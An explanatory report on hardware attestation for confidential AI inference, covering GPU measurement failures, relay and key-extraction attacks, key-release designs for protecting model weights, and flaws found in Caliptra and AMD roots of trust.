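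Attestation can also fail when the GPU is fine. Intel's attestation service normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and if NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. A long delay can have the same effect because the nonce may expire. Intel recommends that customers build in retries, and it offers a local verifier to reduce dependence on NVIDIA's service.

### Failures at measurement index 9

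In early 2026, some H100s on Google Cloud that appeared healthy began to fail attestation after a restart. lripoll96 (2026) reported the problem in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, issue 132 in nvtrust, NVIDIA's public repository of attestation tools. The affected machines were confidential virtual machines on Intel processors, each with one H100.

The first failure in the report was on 19 February, after a reboot. The customer fixed it by stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again from Google's console. On 1 March a freshly started machine passed. It rebooted automatically the next day and failed again. Each failure persisted through further reboots until a full stop and start cleared it.

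Only one measurement was wrong. The reference file had a hash beginning 4b3ed0f8 at index 9, but the GPU reported one beginning c80a9b62. The signature, nonce, certificates and version numbers all passed. Both failures produced the same wrong hash, so random corruption is unlikely.

The pattern doesn't rule out an attack, because malicious firmware that survived a reboot but not a full stop would produce much the same results. A full stop may also release the physical GPU. The next start could then assign a different one, and a pass would provide no evidence about the first. The token includes a unique device identifier, so a customer can compare tokens from before and after the stop to check whether the GPU changed.

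The best evidence for a false alarm is that Google Cloud lists the index 9 mismatch as a known issue, recommends the same full stop and start, and says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA. lripoll96 also mentions an earlier nvtrust discussion of a mismatch at the same index. Neither Google's notice nor the GitHub report gives a cause. One guess that would fit the behaviour is that the measurement picks up some state left over from the previous boot.

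lripoll96 asked NVIDIA what index 9 measures and whether any documentation explains the indexes. The result identified the source only as "Firmware". This makes it hard for customers to judge the risk of a mismatch themselves. An operator who is tired of restarting machines might be tempted to ignore index 9, but would then miss a real change to whatever it covers. Accepting the one known wrong hash would be less dangerous than ignoring the index. Even then, the operator would need NVIDIA to confirm what the hash represents.

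### Repaired memory and mistaken reference values

A hardware repair can also cause a mismatch. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, so the owner doesn't have to return the GPU. The repair changes the GPU's measured hardware configuration, even though the firmware stays the same. NVIDIA warned that five driver releases in the 550 series didn't recognise the new values and might fail attestation on repaired GPUs. Release 550.127.05 fixed this.

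The reference value can be wrong. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes such a case for the GPUs in GB200 racks. The GPU measures its early firmware and puts the hash in its DICE certificate. It also writes the hash to a register, where the hardware mixes in further state, and reports the register's final value as measurement 4. NVIDIA generated the reference value from the hash in the certificate, so a verifier that compares measurement 4 directly with the reference file would find a mismatch even on an unmodified GPU.

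The same troubleshooting guide also lists unsupported firmware versions and "devtools" mode, a setting for developers, as causes of a mismatch. The devtools mismatch is a useful warning, because a GPU in that mode shouldn't handle a customer's secrets.

### Acting on a failure

The appropriate response depends on which check failed:

| What failed | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier couldn't get a reference file | Network fault, or an unsupported version | Retry, then check the driver and VBIOS versions |
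| The nonce didn't match | Software fault, or a replayed report | Ask again with a new nonce |
| A measurement didn't match | Developer mode, a hardware repair, a faulty reference value or altered firmware | Reset the GPU, reload the driver and ask again |
| A reference file's certificate has expired or NVIDIA has revoked it | The file is out of date, or NVIDIA has retired the release | Install a release with valid reference values |
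| NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's certificate | NVIDIA no longer vouches for the GPU's identity | Replace the GPU |

If a measurement mismatch persists after a reset, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. This advice is sensible in general, but an operator should check for a known issue before scrapping an expensive GPU. It also helps to save the failed report before resetting the device, because the reset may remove the only evidence of an attack.

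A failed attestation alone doesn't show that someone has tampered with the GPU. Whoever controls the host can also cause a failure by blocking the messages. The key server should withhold the key after any failure, whatever the cause, because a wrong pass could expose the model, while a false alarm causes some downtime.

### How far a pass goes

A pass means an unrevoked, NVIDIA-certified key signed the verifier's nonce together with measurements that match NVIDIA's reference values. This is strong evidence against replayed reports and unauthorised firmware, provided nobody has copied the key out of the GPU. It doesn't mean the firmware is free of bugs, or that nobody has exploited one since the GPU started.

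Nearly every part of this result depends on NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, certifies its identity, publishes the expected values and answers the revocation requests. Census Labs, a security firm that tested H100 attestation on Google Cloud, found that the main steps worked as expected but criticised firmware trust anchors that outsiders can't verify and a signing system that concentrates trust in the vendors. A local verifier can catch a mistake in NVIDIA's attestation service but can't establish whether the firmware that NVIDIA published is trustworthy.

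A fresh nonce also doesn't prove that the GPU that signed the report is the one that will receive the model. A malicious driver could forward the nonce to a healthy GPU in another machine, return that GPU's report and send the customer's data somewhere else. The verifier relies on the driver to prevent this, but GPU attestation doesn't check the driver. Google Cloud therefore advises customers to turn on secure boot for the virtual machine, so it loads only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the customer whose modified driver passed attestation reached a similar conclusion and suggested verifying the driver as part of the CPU's attestation.

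## When a whole serving node is in a known state

A company that sends its model's weights to a rented server depends on more than one GPU. It depends on the whole serving node: the CPUs, accelerators, network cards and management controller, and the software that runs the model on them. The company would like to reason that a verifier has accepted the node's evidence, so the node is running known code. That conclusion follows only if six premises hold:

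1. The evidence covers everything on the node that matters.
2. The code that took the measurements is honest, and nobody has copied its keys.
3. Nobody can forge the signatures.
4. The reference values describe acceptable code.
5. Nothing has changed since the measurements.
6. The devices that sent the evidence are the ones that will run the model.

If the company is 95% sure of each of the six premises and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion. Bugs and physical attacks threaten the measuring code and its keys, and a broken signature algorithm would allow forgery. The other four premises can fail even when every root of trust on the node works.

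### A modified driver that passed

The driver's reference file covers only the GPU firmware that NVIDIA's kernel modules deliver, not the modules themselves, which are the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system's kernel. The developer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, whose modified driver passed NVIDIA's attestation, had assumed that the file contained hashes of those modules.

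This gap matters because the driver holds the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. A modified driver could pass them to the host's operator, who could then decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. The GPU's own report would still be accurate, because its firmware would be unchanged.

The CPU's evidence can cover the driver. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the machine's memory and isolates it from the host's operator. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents at launch and signs the result on request.

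The driver usually loads later, from the virtual machine's disk, so the measurements must also cover the disk. The developer suggested two Linux features for this. With dm-verity, the kernel checks every block it reads from a read-only disk against a tree of hashes, so measuring the hash at the top of the tree covers the whole disk. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) instead hashes individual files before use and can add each hash to a measurement register. The modified module would either have failed to load or changed the top hash under dm-verity, and its own hash would have appeared in the record under IMA.

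A node without confidential virtual machines can use a TPM to measure the host's startup firmware, bootloader and kernel. This suits an owner who wants to detect an intruder on their own server. It's much less useful to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator of an ordinary host can read the GPU's memory without changing any measured code.

### Network cards, switches and the management controller

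The CPU and GPU are only two of the parts that produce evidence:

| Part of the node | What measures it |
|---|---|
| GPU firmware | The GPU, or a root of trust beside it |
| Driver, operating system and model server inside a confidential virtual machine | The CPU at launch, then dm-verity or IMA |
| Host operating system | A TPM, if the operator uses one |
| Network card firmware | The card, on recent NVIDIA models |
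| Switch firmware | A root of trust inside or beside the switch chip |
| Management controller firmware | An external root of trust, where the board has one |

The switch tray of a GB200 rack, which connects the rack's GPUs, provides this evidence by two separate routes. According to NVIDIA, the tray's management controller gathers the measurements that the external roots of trust have signed. The TPM's measurements of the bootloaders travel over a different management network, so a verifier that queries only the controller doesn't receive them.

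The management controller can't alter another component's measurements, because each root of trust signs its own. But a compromised controller could replay an old, healthy report if the operator doesn't supply a nonce. The tray's command-line tool makes the nonce optional and lets the controller choose one if it's omitted, so the controller could reuse the nonce from the old report. An operator who always supplies a fresh nonce prevents this.

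Evidence also can't establish that the list of devices is complete. A malicious card in a spare slot won't send a report. Even for GPUs, the verifier has to check how many reported. Intel accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns one overall result for them, so if a node has eight GPUs and its software sends evidence for only seven, the result can still be a pass. The policy for that node should require eight entries with eight different device identities.

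Measuring every chip on the node may be both impractical and unnecessary. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, part of a design for serving models in confidential virtual machines, requires the attested boundary to include any component that can read the weights, prompts, responses, intermediate results or request metadata in plaintext. Components outside the boundary handle only encrypted data, so a network card with malicious firmware can drop or delay traffic but can't read the weights.

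This works well for a company that only wants to keep its weights secret. It's less useful to someone who wants to know what the whole node is doing, such as an auditor checking that a server runs only approved software, because the unmeasured parts could be doing anything that doesn't need the plaintext. If the model is too large for one GPU, the boundary also has to include every path between GPUs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic on serving models this way, leaves the security of those connections out of scope.

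### Signed code and safe code

A matching measurement shows that the device runs code for which someone published a reference value. NVIDIA generates GPU reference files when it builds each driver and VBIOS release, so a release with an undiscovered flaw also gets a valid reference file.

A vendor can withdraw a bad release, but this helps only after somebody has found the flaw and the vendor has acted. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022, vulnerable platforms kept a trusted attestation status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. Vendors have a reason to delay, because machines running a revoked version fail attestation until their operators update them.

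Some measurements have no reference value. In version 4.0 of its guide to the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA provides a reference value for TPM register 0, which covers the startup firmware, but none for registers 1 to 5. Register 4 covers the bootloaders, including the code that loads the kernel, so the TPM records a change to the bootloader but the verifier has no reference value to compare it with. For the tray's other measurements, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any that lack a reference value. An operator could still detect changes by recording the values from a newly installed tray and investigating any later difference, although this assumes the tray was uncompromised when installed.

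The chip maker usually has no reference values for the software that serves the model. One party has to build the virtual machine's image, and the others have to decide whether to accept its hash. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules. They don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code, and only high-assurance deployments may call for source review. The white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic calls for source code that all parties can audit, because the model's owner worries about code that leaks weights and users worry about code that leaks their prompts.

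A party that builds the program alone could add something that isn't in the source, so access to the source isn't enough. The white paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Each party can then build the program, hash it and compare the hash with the one in the evidence. Every stage has to be reproducible, from the compiler to the tool that packages the final image. The paper also recommends removing third-party code wherever possible, since a flaw in one library can expose everything the program decrypts.

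Reproducible builds make a hash meaningful to the person checking it by letting them match it to specific source code. Neither reproducible builds nor attestation can rule out an unnoticed flaw in that source.

### Measuring packages one at a time

Using one hash for a large image causes problems even when everyone involved is honest. Firmware for a management controller is a small operating system made of many packages, such as a web server and a cryptography library, but the manufacturer signs and measures it as a single file. If researchers find a flaw in one library, the verifier can't tell from the hash whether an image contains the flaw. Replacing the library also requires signing the whole image again.

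Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense were scheduled to present an alternative at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit. According to their abstract, published by CHIPS Alliance, each package would have its own entry in a public log that allows additions but no changes. The machine would measure each package, combine the measurements into a single hash called a Merkle root, and extend that root into a TPM register.

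A Merkle root is the top of a tree of hashes. For four packages, A to D:

**left = H(H(A) || H(B))**

**right = H(H(C) || H(D))**

**root = H(left || right)**

To prove that package C is in the image, the machine supplies the hash of D and the value of "left". The verifier hashes its own copy of C, works up the tree and checks that it arrives at the same root. With 1,024 packages, the proof needs only ten hashes.

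This would let a verifier reject every image, in any release, that contains a particular bad library. The abstract also claims protection against rollback. But a proof about package C doesn't cover the other packages, so the tree could also contain an extra package from an attacker. To rule that out, the verifier has to recalculate the root from the complete list of package hashes. The log makes a package's publication visible to everyone, which discourages a vendor from quietly shipping a special version to one customer, but a published package can still be unsafe.

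### Attacks after boot

Measurements describe code as it was when the device loaded it. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running model server can take control of it without changing any file, and a later attestation will return the same healthy measurements.

GPUs have this problem too. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that other researchers demonstrated on NVIDIA GPUs. A GPU program copies data into a fixed-size array, and the attacker controls how much it copies. The excess data overwrites a return address, which determines where the program continues, so the attacker can redirect it. Hashing the program at load time would not detect this attack. NVIDIA's GPUs also lack a way to mark memory as data only, so an attacker who can write to memory may be able to run what they wrote.

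An attacker on the CPU side can change the outcome without modifying any GPU program. In the paper's example, a robot has several approved vision models, and the attacker replaces the one that detects obstacles with another that also has a valid hash but rarely reports obstacles.

WarpGuard is designed to detect such attacks by tracing the paths that the CPU and GPU programs take and comparing them with a map of permitted paths. It also checks that each point in the CPU program launches only the GPU programs allowed there. In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, it detected the hijacking attack with overhead that Lindenmeier and colleagues call moderate. But the design assumes the operating system and GPU driver are trustworthy, and it does not cover attacks that inject new code. It is also for embedded devices, which are an easier case than a server answering thousands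 of users at once.

The host may also interfere without entering the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's system processor but leaves the command queue's metadata unencrypted in shared memory. A malicious host could change this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers recommend encrypting the metadata too.

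The standard reply is to attest again at regular intervals, with a new nonce each time. This catches some changes. If someone updates a device's firmware or unlocks debugging, a well-designed root of trust records it, and the next report will differ. IMA also adds to the record when the system loads a new kernel module. But re-attestation can't detect an attack that exists only in memory, and it may be too slow for the attacks it can detect. A 140 GB model takes less than two minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, so an attacker could probably copy the weights before the next hourly check. Withdrawing the key from the key server also doesn't erase it from a machine that already has it.

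Operators can make this kind of attack harder by restarting nodes often, which removes anything stored only in memory, and by building images with a read-only disk, no remote login and few permitted network connections. All of these depend on the measured image, so attestation can confirm that the protections were in place at boot, but not that they kept working afterward.

### Evidence borrowed from another machine

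Even if the nonce is fresh, an attacker can relay it to a healthy GPU in another machine and return that GPU's report while the model runs on an unprotected server.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail*. They first copied an attestation key from an Intel server by tapping its memory, which let them forge evidence for a TDX virtual machine. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. An application for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model both accepted the result, although they were running without any protection. Both relied on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for deploying software in TDX virtual machines. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces the weakness to NVIDIA's reports, which aren't tied to the virtual machine that uses the GPU.

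Combined attestation is the main defence. Intel says a GPU alone gives incomplete protection and recommends checking it together with the virtual machine. Its client software collects evidence from both, Intel's service verifies the CPU part, NVIDIA's service verifies the GPU part, and the customer receives one signed token containing both results. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (2026) propose a common format for such results on Microsoft's Azure cloud in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

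Putting the CPU and GPU results in one token shows only that they arrived together, not that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. Using the same nonce for both doesn't show this either, because an attacker can forward a nonce anywhere. But if the CPU's evidence shows that the virtual machine runs a genuine driver, the verifier can rely on that driver to attest the GPU it has an encrypted session with and not to fetch a report from elsewhere. A modified driver could fetch such a report, which is another reason to measure the driver.

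The link therefore depends entirely on the CPU's evidence, which Chuang and colleagues could forge. A tighter connection between the GPU's report and the virtual machine wouldn't have protected a model's weights. The key to the weights normally goes to software on the CPU, so an attacker who can impersonate the CPU receives the key without needing the GPU. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper describes an alternative in which the CPU only passes on encrypted data and only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, so a forged CPU report wouldn't help an attacker steal them. But in NVIDIA's current design, the virtual machine handles the data in plaintext first, so the design needs both the CPU's and the GPU's evidence.

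Other defences check where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular CPUs known to be in secure buildings. Rezabek (2026) describes Proof of Cloud, which ties a virtual machine's evidence to the cloud provider's root of trust, so a remote verifier can confirm that the machine is in a known data centre. The method allows for hostile software on the host but relies on the provider to guard the building and issue certificates correctly. That seems a reasonable trade for a customer of a large cloud company, though it does not protect customers from an attack by the provider itself.

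Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to recognise the physical chip instead. Their program measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different regions of memory. Chips differ slightly, so the resulting pattern is a kind of fingerprint. During six hours at full load, one GPU's pattern varied by a median of only 0.09 clock cycles. The pattern would expose a relay, because the GPU that answered would have the wrong one. They also timed network messages to estimate location, and placed a B200 GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre.

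The method needs no key from the manufacturer, but the evidence for it is thin. The fingerprint test separated two chips of different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The harder claim, that it can separate chips of the same model, relies on earlier research. Alpay and Alpay don't try to prove that firmware is intact, and they present the certificate as a check on cooperative hosts. A hostile host that controls what the program reports might be able to replay a recorded pattern.

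### Releasing the key to a model's weights

Suppose an AI developer wants to run its model on an eight-GPU node in another company's data centre, without letting that company see the weights. The sequence below follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with the method for delivering the key from Pattern Labs and Anthropic:

1. The developer builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the weights, and gives the decryption key and a release policy to a key server.
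2. The data centre's operator sets up the firmware, switches the GPUs to confidential mode and launches the image.
3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce.
4. Software in the virtual machine makes a new key pair. It then collects evidence from the CPU and all eight GPUs, together with measurements of its own image, all bound to the nonce. The CPU's evidence also includes the new public key.
5. The verifier checks everything against the reference values and the policy.
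6. If the checks pass, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over the encrypted channel.

The public key in the fourth step prevents a relay attack on the CPU side. An attacker could forward genuine evidence from a healthy virtual machine but couldn't read the reply, because only that virtual machine has the private key.

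| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The operator installs a modified GPU driver in the image | The image's measurements don't match, and the key server sends nothing |
| A GPU runs old firmware with a known flaw | The key server refuses only if NVIDIA has revoked the release or the policy sets a minimum version |
| One GPU is missing from the evidence | The key server refuses only if the policy requires eight |
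| The attacker has a stolen CPU attestation key | The attacker gets the decryption key |
| The attacker exploits the model server an hour later | The weights are already in memory, and the check doesn't help |
| An administrator of the key server changes the policy | The key server releases the key to whoever the new policy allows |

The last case doesn't involve the node at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account on a cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key server's policy to give themselves access, and decrypts the weights without faking any evidence. The paper compares three places for the key server:

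| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may support attestation already | A policy edit can bypass attestation |
| A machine that the model's owner controls | Cloud administrators can't edit the policy | The owner has to secure the machine, its network connection and its attestation checks |
| Inside the protected environment that runs the model | The key never leaves that environment | Difficult to build, especially without permanent storage |

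For the most dangerous models, the paper favours the third option. It cites a RAND report that grades the security of model weights from level 1 to 5. The top two levels are meant to withstand theft by state-backed attackers, and at those levels the key has to be created inside the protected environment and stay there. The paper also suggests connecting the key server only when a node needs to load the weights, and logging every use of the key.

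NVIDIA acknowledges that its own version of the scheme doesn't protect against flaws in the model-serving code, a malicious image from the model's provider, an application that logs users' prompts, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels or physical attacks. It also doesn't stop the operator from switching the node off. The scheme does protect against a curious administrator with full control of the host, a threat that neither disk encryption nor an ordinary virtual machine addresses.

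According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the security company Fortanix has a version of this scheme validated on Dell servers with AMD processors and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs.

### Designs that AI developers have published

*Confidential Inference Systems* is the most detailed public account from a leading AI developer. Anthropic wrote it with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. The paper gives design principles and a reference design for protecting both model weights and users' data, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

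Apple has gone further in deployment. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for Apple devices to process themselves, and it originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that new workloads would run on Google Cloud, the system's first use of another company's data centres. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* lists the parts as NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models.

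Apple's requirements focus on protecting users' data and address some of the assumptions that attestation alone does not verify. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists five requirements. Stateless computation means that a node keeps nothing about a request after answering it, which limits what a later intruder can find. A ban on privileged access at run time removes administrators' usual means of access. Verifiable transparency is meant to let outsiders inspect the software behind the measurements. The other two are technical enforcement of the guarantees and a design that prevents attackers from singling out one user. Apple has also offered researchers up to $1 million for serious vulnerabilities in the system, according to Neowin. This offer is better evidence than a promise, but it rewards only flaws that someone finds and reports.

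The language model vendor Cohere describes a more conventional arrangement in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service runs the model in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier. The evidence includes the environment's encryption key, so a customer can check the result and then encrypt a prompt that only the attested environment can read.

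Some developers use the technology mainly to protect weights on customers' premises, where the customer has physical control of the server. NVIDIA says SpaceXAI and Dell use it this way on Blackwell GPUs, and that Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for speech models. This setting is demanding for a scheme whose threat model excludes physical attacks, because the customer may be the party with the strongest interest in copying the weights.

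*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It argues that the same boundary would protect users' queries and the model weights, so a thief would have to defeat the protection on one to reach the other.

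## Bugs and physical attacks on roots of trust

A verifier that accepts a device's evidence assumes that the device's code measured the firmware correctly and that nobody has copied the key that signed the measurements. Both assumptions can fail. Researchers have found a bug in Caliptra that lets it report the hash of genuine firmware while altered firmware runs, and have extracted the secrets behind attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors.

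### Searching for bugs with AI agents

In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues published the results of MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents they built to look for flaws in open-source roots of trust. Many serious bugs in a root of trust don't cause crashes, which automated tools often rely on to detect bugs. For example, if a root of trust doesn't check who sent a command, the command works normally for a sender who shouldn't be able to use it.

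Good security code can also look like a mistake. OpenTitan's first mutable boot stage represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These values differ in eight bits, so a fault that flips one bit can't turn false into true. An agent that didn't know this might report the odd values as an error, or miss a place where the programmers forgot to use them.

MJOLNIR therefore gives its agents a threat model for each project, at most 90 lines long. A scan has five steps:

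1. An agent surveys the project and summarises its design, including its deliberate safeguards.
2. Other agents each examine one source file and report suspected bugs.
3. Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
4. A reviewing agent, with instructions to be sceptical, rejects reports that the source code doesn't support.
5. Another agent tries to trigger each remaining bug with a test in the project's own test system. The reviewing agent then checks that the test didn't alter the code it was testing.

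The team scanned about 72,000 lines of code in six targets, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. OpenPRoT, the third project, is firmware for chips that check a server's other components before letting them start.

| Target | Scans | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 9, three with each of three models | 37 |
| Caliptra MCU ROM and update protocols | 1 | 9 |
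| Caliptra DICE Protection Environment | 1 | 0 |
| OpenTitan first mutable boot stage | 1 | 3 |
| OpenTitan chip design (RTL) | 1 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 1 | 10 |

The total of 64 probably counts some bugs more than once, because MacDonald and colleagues didn't remove duplicates between the nine scans of the runtime firmware. The three scans with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 24 confirmed findings, but a rough comparison of their locations suggests only 16 separate issues. The total also leaves out some findings that are probably real. The scans with Gemini 4 Argon left about 68 findings, of which the maintainers checked a random sample of 12 and confirmed 10.

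The maintainers often disagreed about what counts as a security bug. At least two of them labelled each of 56 findings from MJOLNIR and competing systems, and they agreed on only 51%, which is no better than chance by the study's own statistic. The second reviewer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit a bug on its own and rejected 32 of the 56, while the main reviewer rejected 15. MacDonald and colleagues, one of whom works on Caliptra, settled the 26 disputes themselves and counted 20 as real. Six of the 24 Flash findings depend on those decisions.

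Much of the disagreement comes from the study's broad definition of a bug, which includes missing safeguards even if an attacker would first need another attack, such as a voltage glitch, to benefit from them. Some of the 64 findings are therefore gaps in protection rather than working attacks. When MJOLNIR triggered a bug, it did so in simulations or tests on ordinary computers, never on a real chip. The study is good evidence that open, professionally reviewed root-of-trust code still has many flaws, but weak evidence about how many an attacker could use.

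### How many bugs does a scan miss?

Nobody knows how many bugs the six targets contain, so MacDonald and colleagues also tested MJOLNIR on known bugs. They took version 2.1.0 of Caliptra's core firmware, from March 2026, and reviewed 295 later code changes. They identified 34 security bugs that maintainers had fixed after the two Gemini models' published training cutoffs. Five of the fixes have public advisories, 22 are other security fixes, and seven improve existing protections, such as erasing secrets from memory.

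One scan with Argon found 17 of the 34 bugs, and one with Flash found 10. The best of the simpler single-agent systems found 12 with Argon and 7 with Flash. The Argon scan found all five bugs that have advisories, although an early prototype of MJOLNIR had originally discovered one of them.

MJOLNIR's sceptical reviewer also rejected real bugs. In the Flash scan, the agents found 18 of the known bugs, but the review stages dismissed eight of them, including the ROM flaw that can hide altered firmware. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound. Repeating the scan helps, because 16 of the 25 issues found in five Flash scans of the runtime firmware appeared in only one scan.

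Attackers can afford the scans too. Scanning Caliptra's runtime firmware cost about $31 with Argon and $180 with Flash. Defenders have an advantage because they can scan code before it goes into a chip. MJOLNIR already runs on proposed changes to three root-of-trust repositories, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months.

### Five published flaws in Caliptra

| Advisory | Severity | What goes wrong |
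|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | High | New MCU firmware can get past Caliptra's check during a hitless update |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Medium | An integrity tag doesn't cover the first blocks of some encrypted data |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Medium | Some commands don't check the sender's privileges or the memory address it supplies |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Medium | Firmware can change between the ROM's check and loading |
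| CVE-2026-11836 | Low | A debug-unlock token for one device can unlock another that shares the same unlock key |

The high-severity flaw could let the MCU receive new firmware that Caliptra hadn't properly verified, because the runtime firmware misinterpreted a function's result. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) credits NVIDIA's offensive security team with finding the flaw. Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 of the runtime firmware fix it.

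Caliptra reserves some commands for the more privileged parts of the chip, but a bug in version 2.1.0 (CVE-2026-7328) made it accept some of these commands from any sender that could reach its mailbox. MacDonald and colleagues write that unprivileged senders could use this to disrupt Caliptra or make it access memory of their choosing.

OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes a narrower problem, in which a privileged local attacker can make Caliptra unavailable and any further harm depends on the chip's design. The two accounts may be compatible, because an attacker might need privileges on the host to send any command yet still count as unprivileged under Caliptra's own rules.

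Four of the 22 bugs without advisories were missing privilege checks of the same kind. One affected the command that extends measurement registers. An unprivileged sender could use it to add an entry that doesn't appear in the log, which would make a healthy chip fail attestation. The sender couldn't use it to erase an entry.

Another bug without an advisory was in a command that was supposed to verify a firmware image and store its hash. The command stored the hash that the sender had supplied instead of the one Caliptra had verified, so a dishonest sender could have put a false measurement in a record that Caliptra would later sign.

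### When the flaw is in the ROM

CVE-2026-11835 matters more for attestation than its medium rating suggests. During an update, Caliptra's ROM verifies the new firmware and then loads it. *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how an attacker can change the firmware between those two steps. The chip then runs the altered code while attestation reports the hash of the genuine version, so the report looks correct to a verifier.

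The attacker must already control the MCU's firmware, and the chip must leave the memory that holds the new firmware unprotected. CVE-2026-5818 was one possible way to gain that control.

The flaw affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists 2.1.2 as unaffected. Neither NVD nor Lutra Security names any chips that contain the affected ROM. If such a chip already exists, its owner can't install 2.1.2 and has to rely on keeping attackers out of the MCU. Judging by their descriptions, at least ten of the 34 known bugs affected ROM code.

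| Where the problem is | Can an update fix it? | What restores trust |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime firmware | Yes | A patched release, which also gives the chip new keys |
| First mutable code (FMC) | Yes, with a full restart | A patched release, which changes the keys of every later stage too |
| ROM or circuits | No | A workaround in later code, if one exists, or a new chip |
| Stolen Unique Device Secret (UDS) | No | Field entropy and a newly recorded identity, or revocation |

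Vendors can sometimes work around a flaw in ROM. One such flaw in some AMD processors let an attacker with administrator rights load malicious microcode. AMD blocked the attack with microcode and firmware updates. A customer's confidential virtual machine can check its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active.

To fix an ordinary firmware bug, the operator has to install the patch, use the version counter or the verifier's policy to reject the flawed release, and fully restart the chip. New keys protect future reports, but they can't recover a model that someone has already copied.

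### AMD's version keys and a stolen seed

On AMD's first processors for confidential virtual machines, one fixed key signed every attestation report. An attacker could reinstall an old, flawed firmware release, extract the key, and then forge reports for any version, including the patched one.

With its third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan, AMD began to derive the key from a secret seed and the firmware's version number. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe a chain of hashes. For a single layer of firmware, it works roughly like this:

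**seed for version 255 = root seed**

**seed for version n − 1 = H(seed for version n)**

The ROM hashes the root seed 250 times to get the seed for version 5, and 251 times for version 4. As with Caliptra's version-specific keys, firmware can calculate the seeds for older versions but not for newer ones. Once AMD has released version 5, a verifier can require a report signed with the version 5 key, which an attacker can't produce using secrets stolen from version 4.

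The scheme fails if anyone obtains the root seed, and Shen and Qin extracted it from a Milan processor using only software. They used an old firmware release and a flaw in the processor's ROM to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The chip prevented firmware from reading the secret fuses but not from writing to them, which was enough for them to work out the seed. Anyone with the seed can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, so they can forge reports from that chip whatever firmware AMD releases next.

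The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to rewrite its firmware, which Shen and Qin did through the management controller. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against an operator with this access. Shen and Qin's result applies to Milan, and they don't claim the attack works on later generations.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on current firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw, AMD replied that no action was needed because an attacker would have to complete the first stage beforehand.

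This reply is unconvincing. Version-dependent keys are meant to protect a patched machine from whatever an attacker learned by running older firmware on it. Milan's ROM has no rollback protection, so the operator can reinstall the old release, and the seed is still the same after the operator restores the new one. A company that releases model weights based on a Milan processor's report should probably stop accepting Milan.

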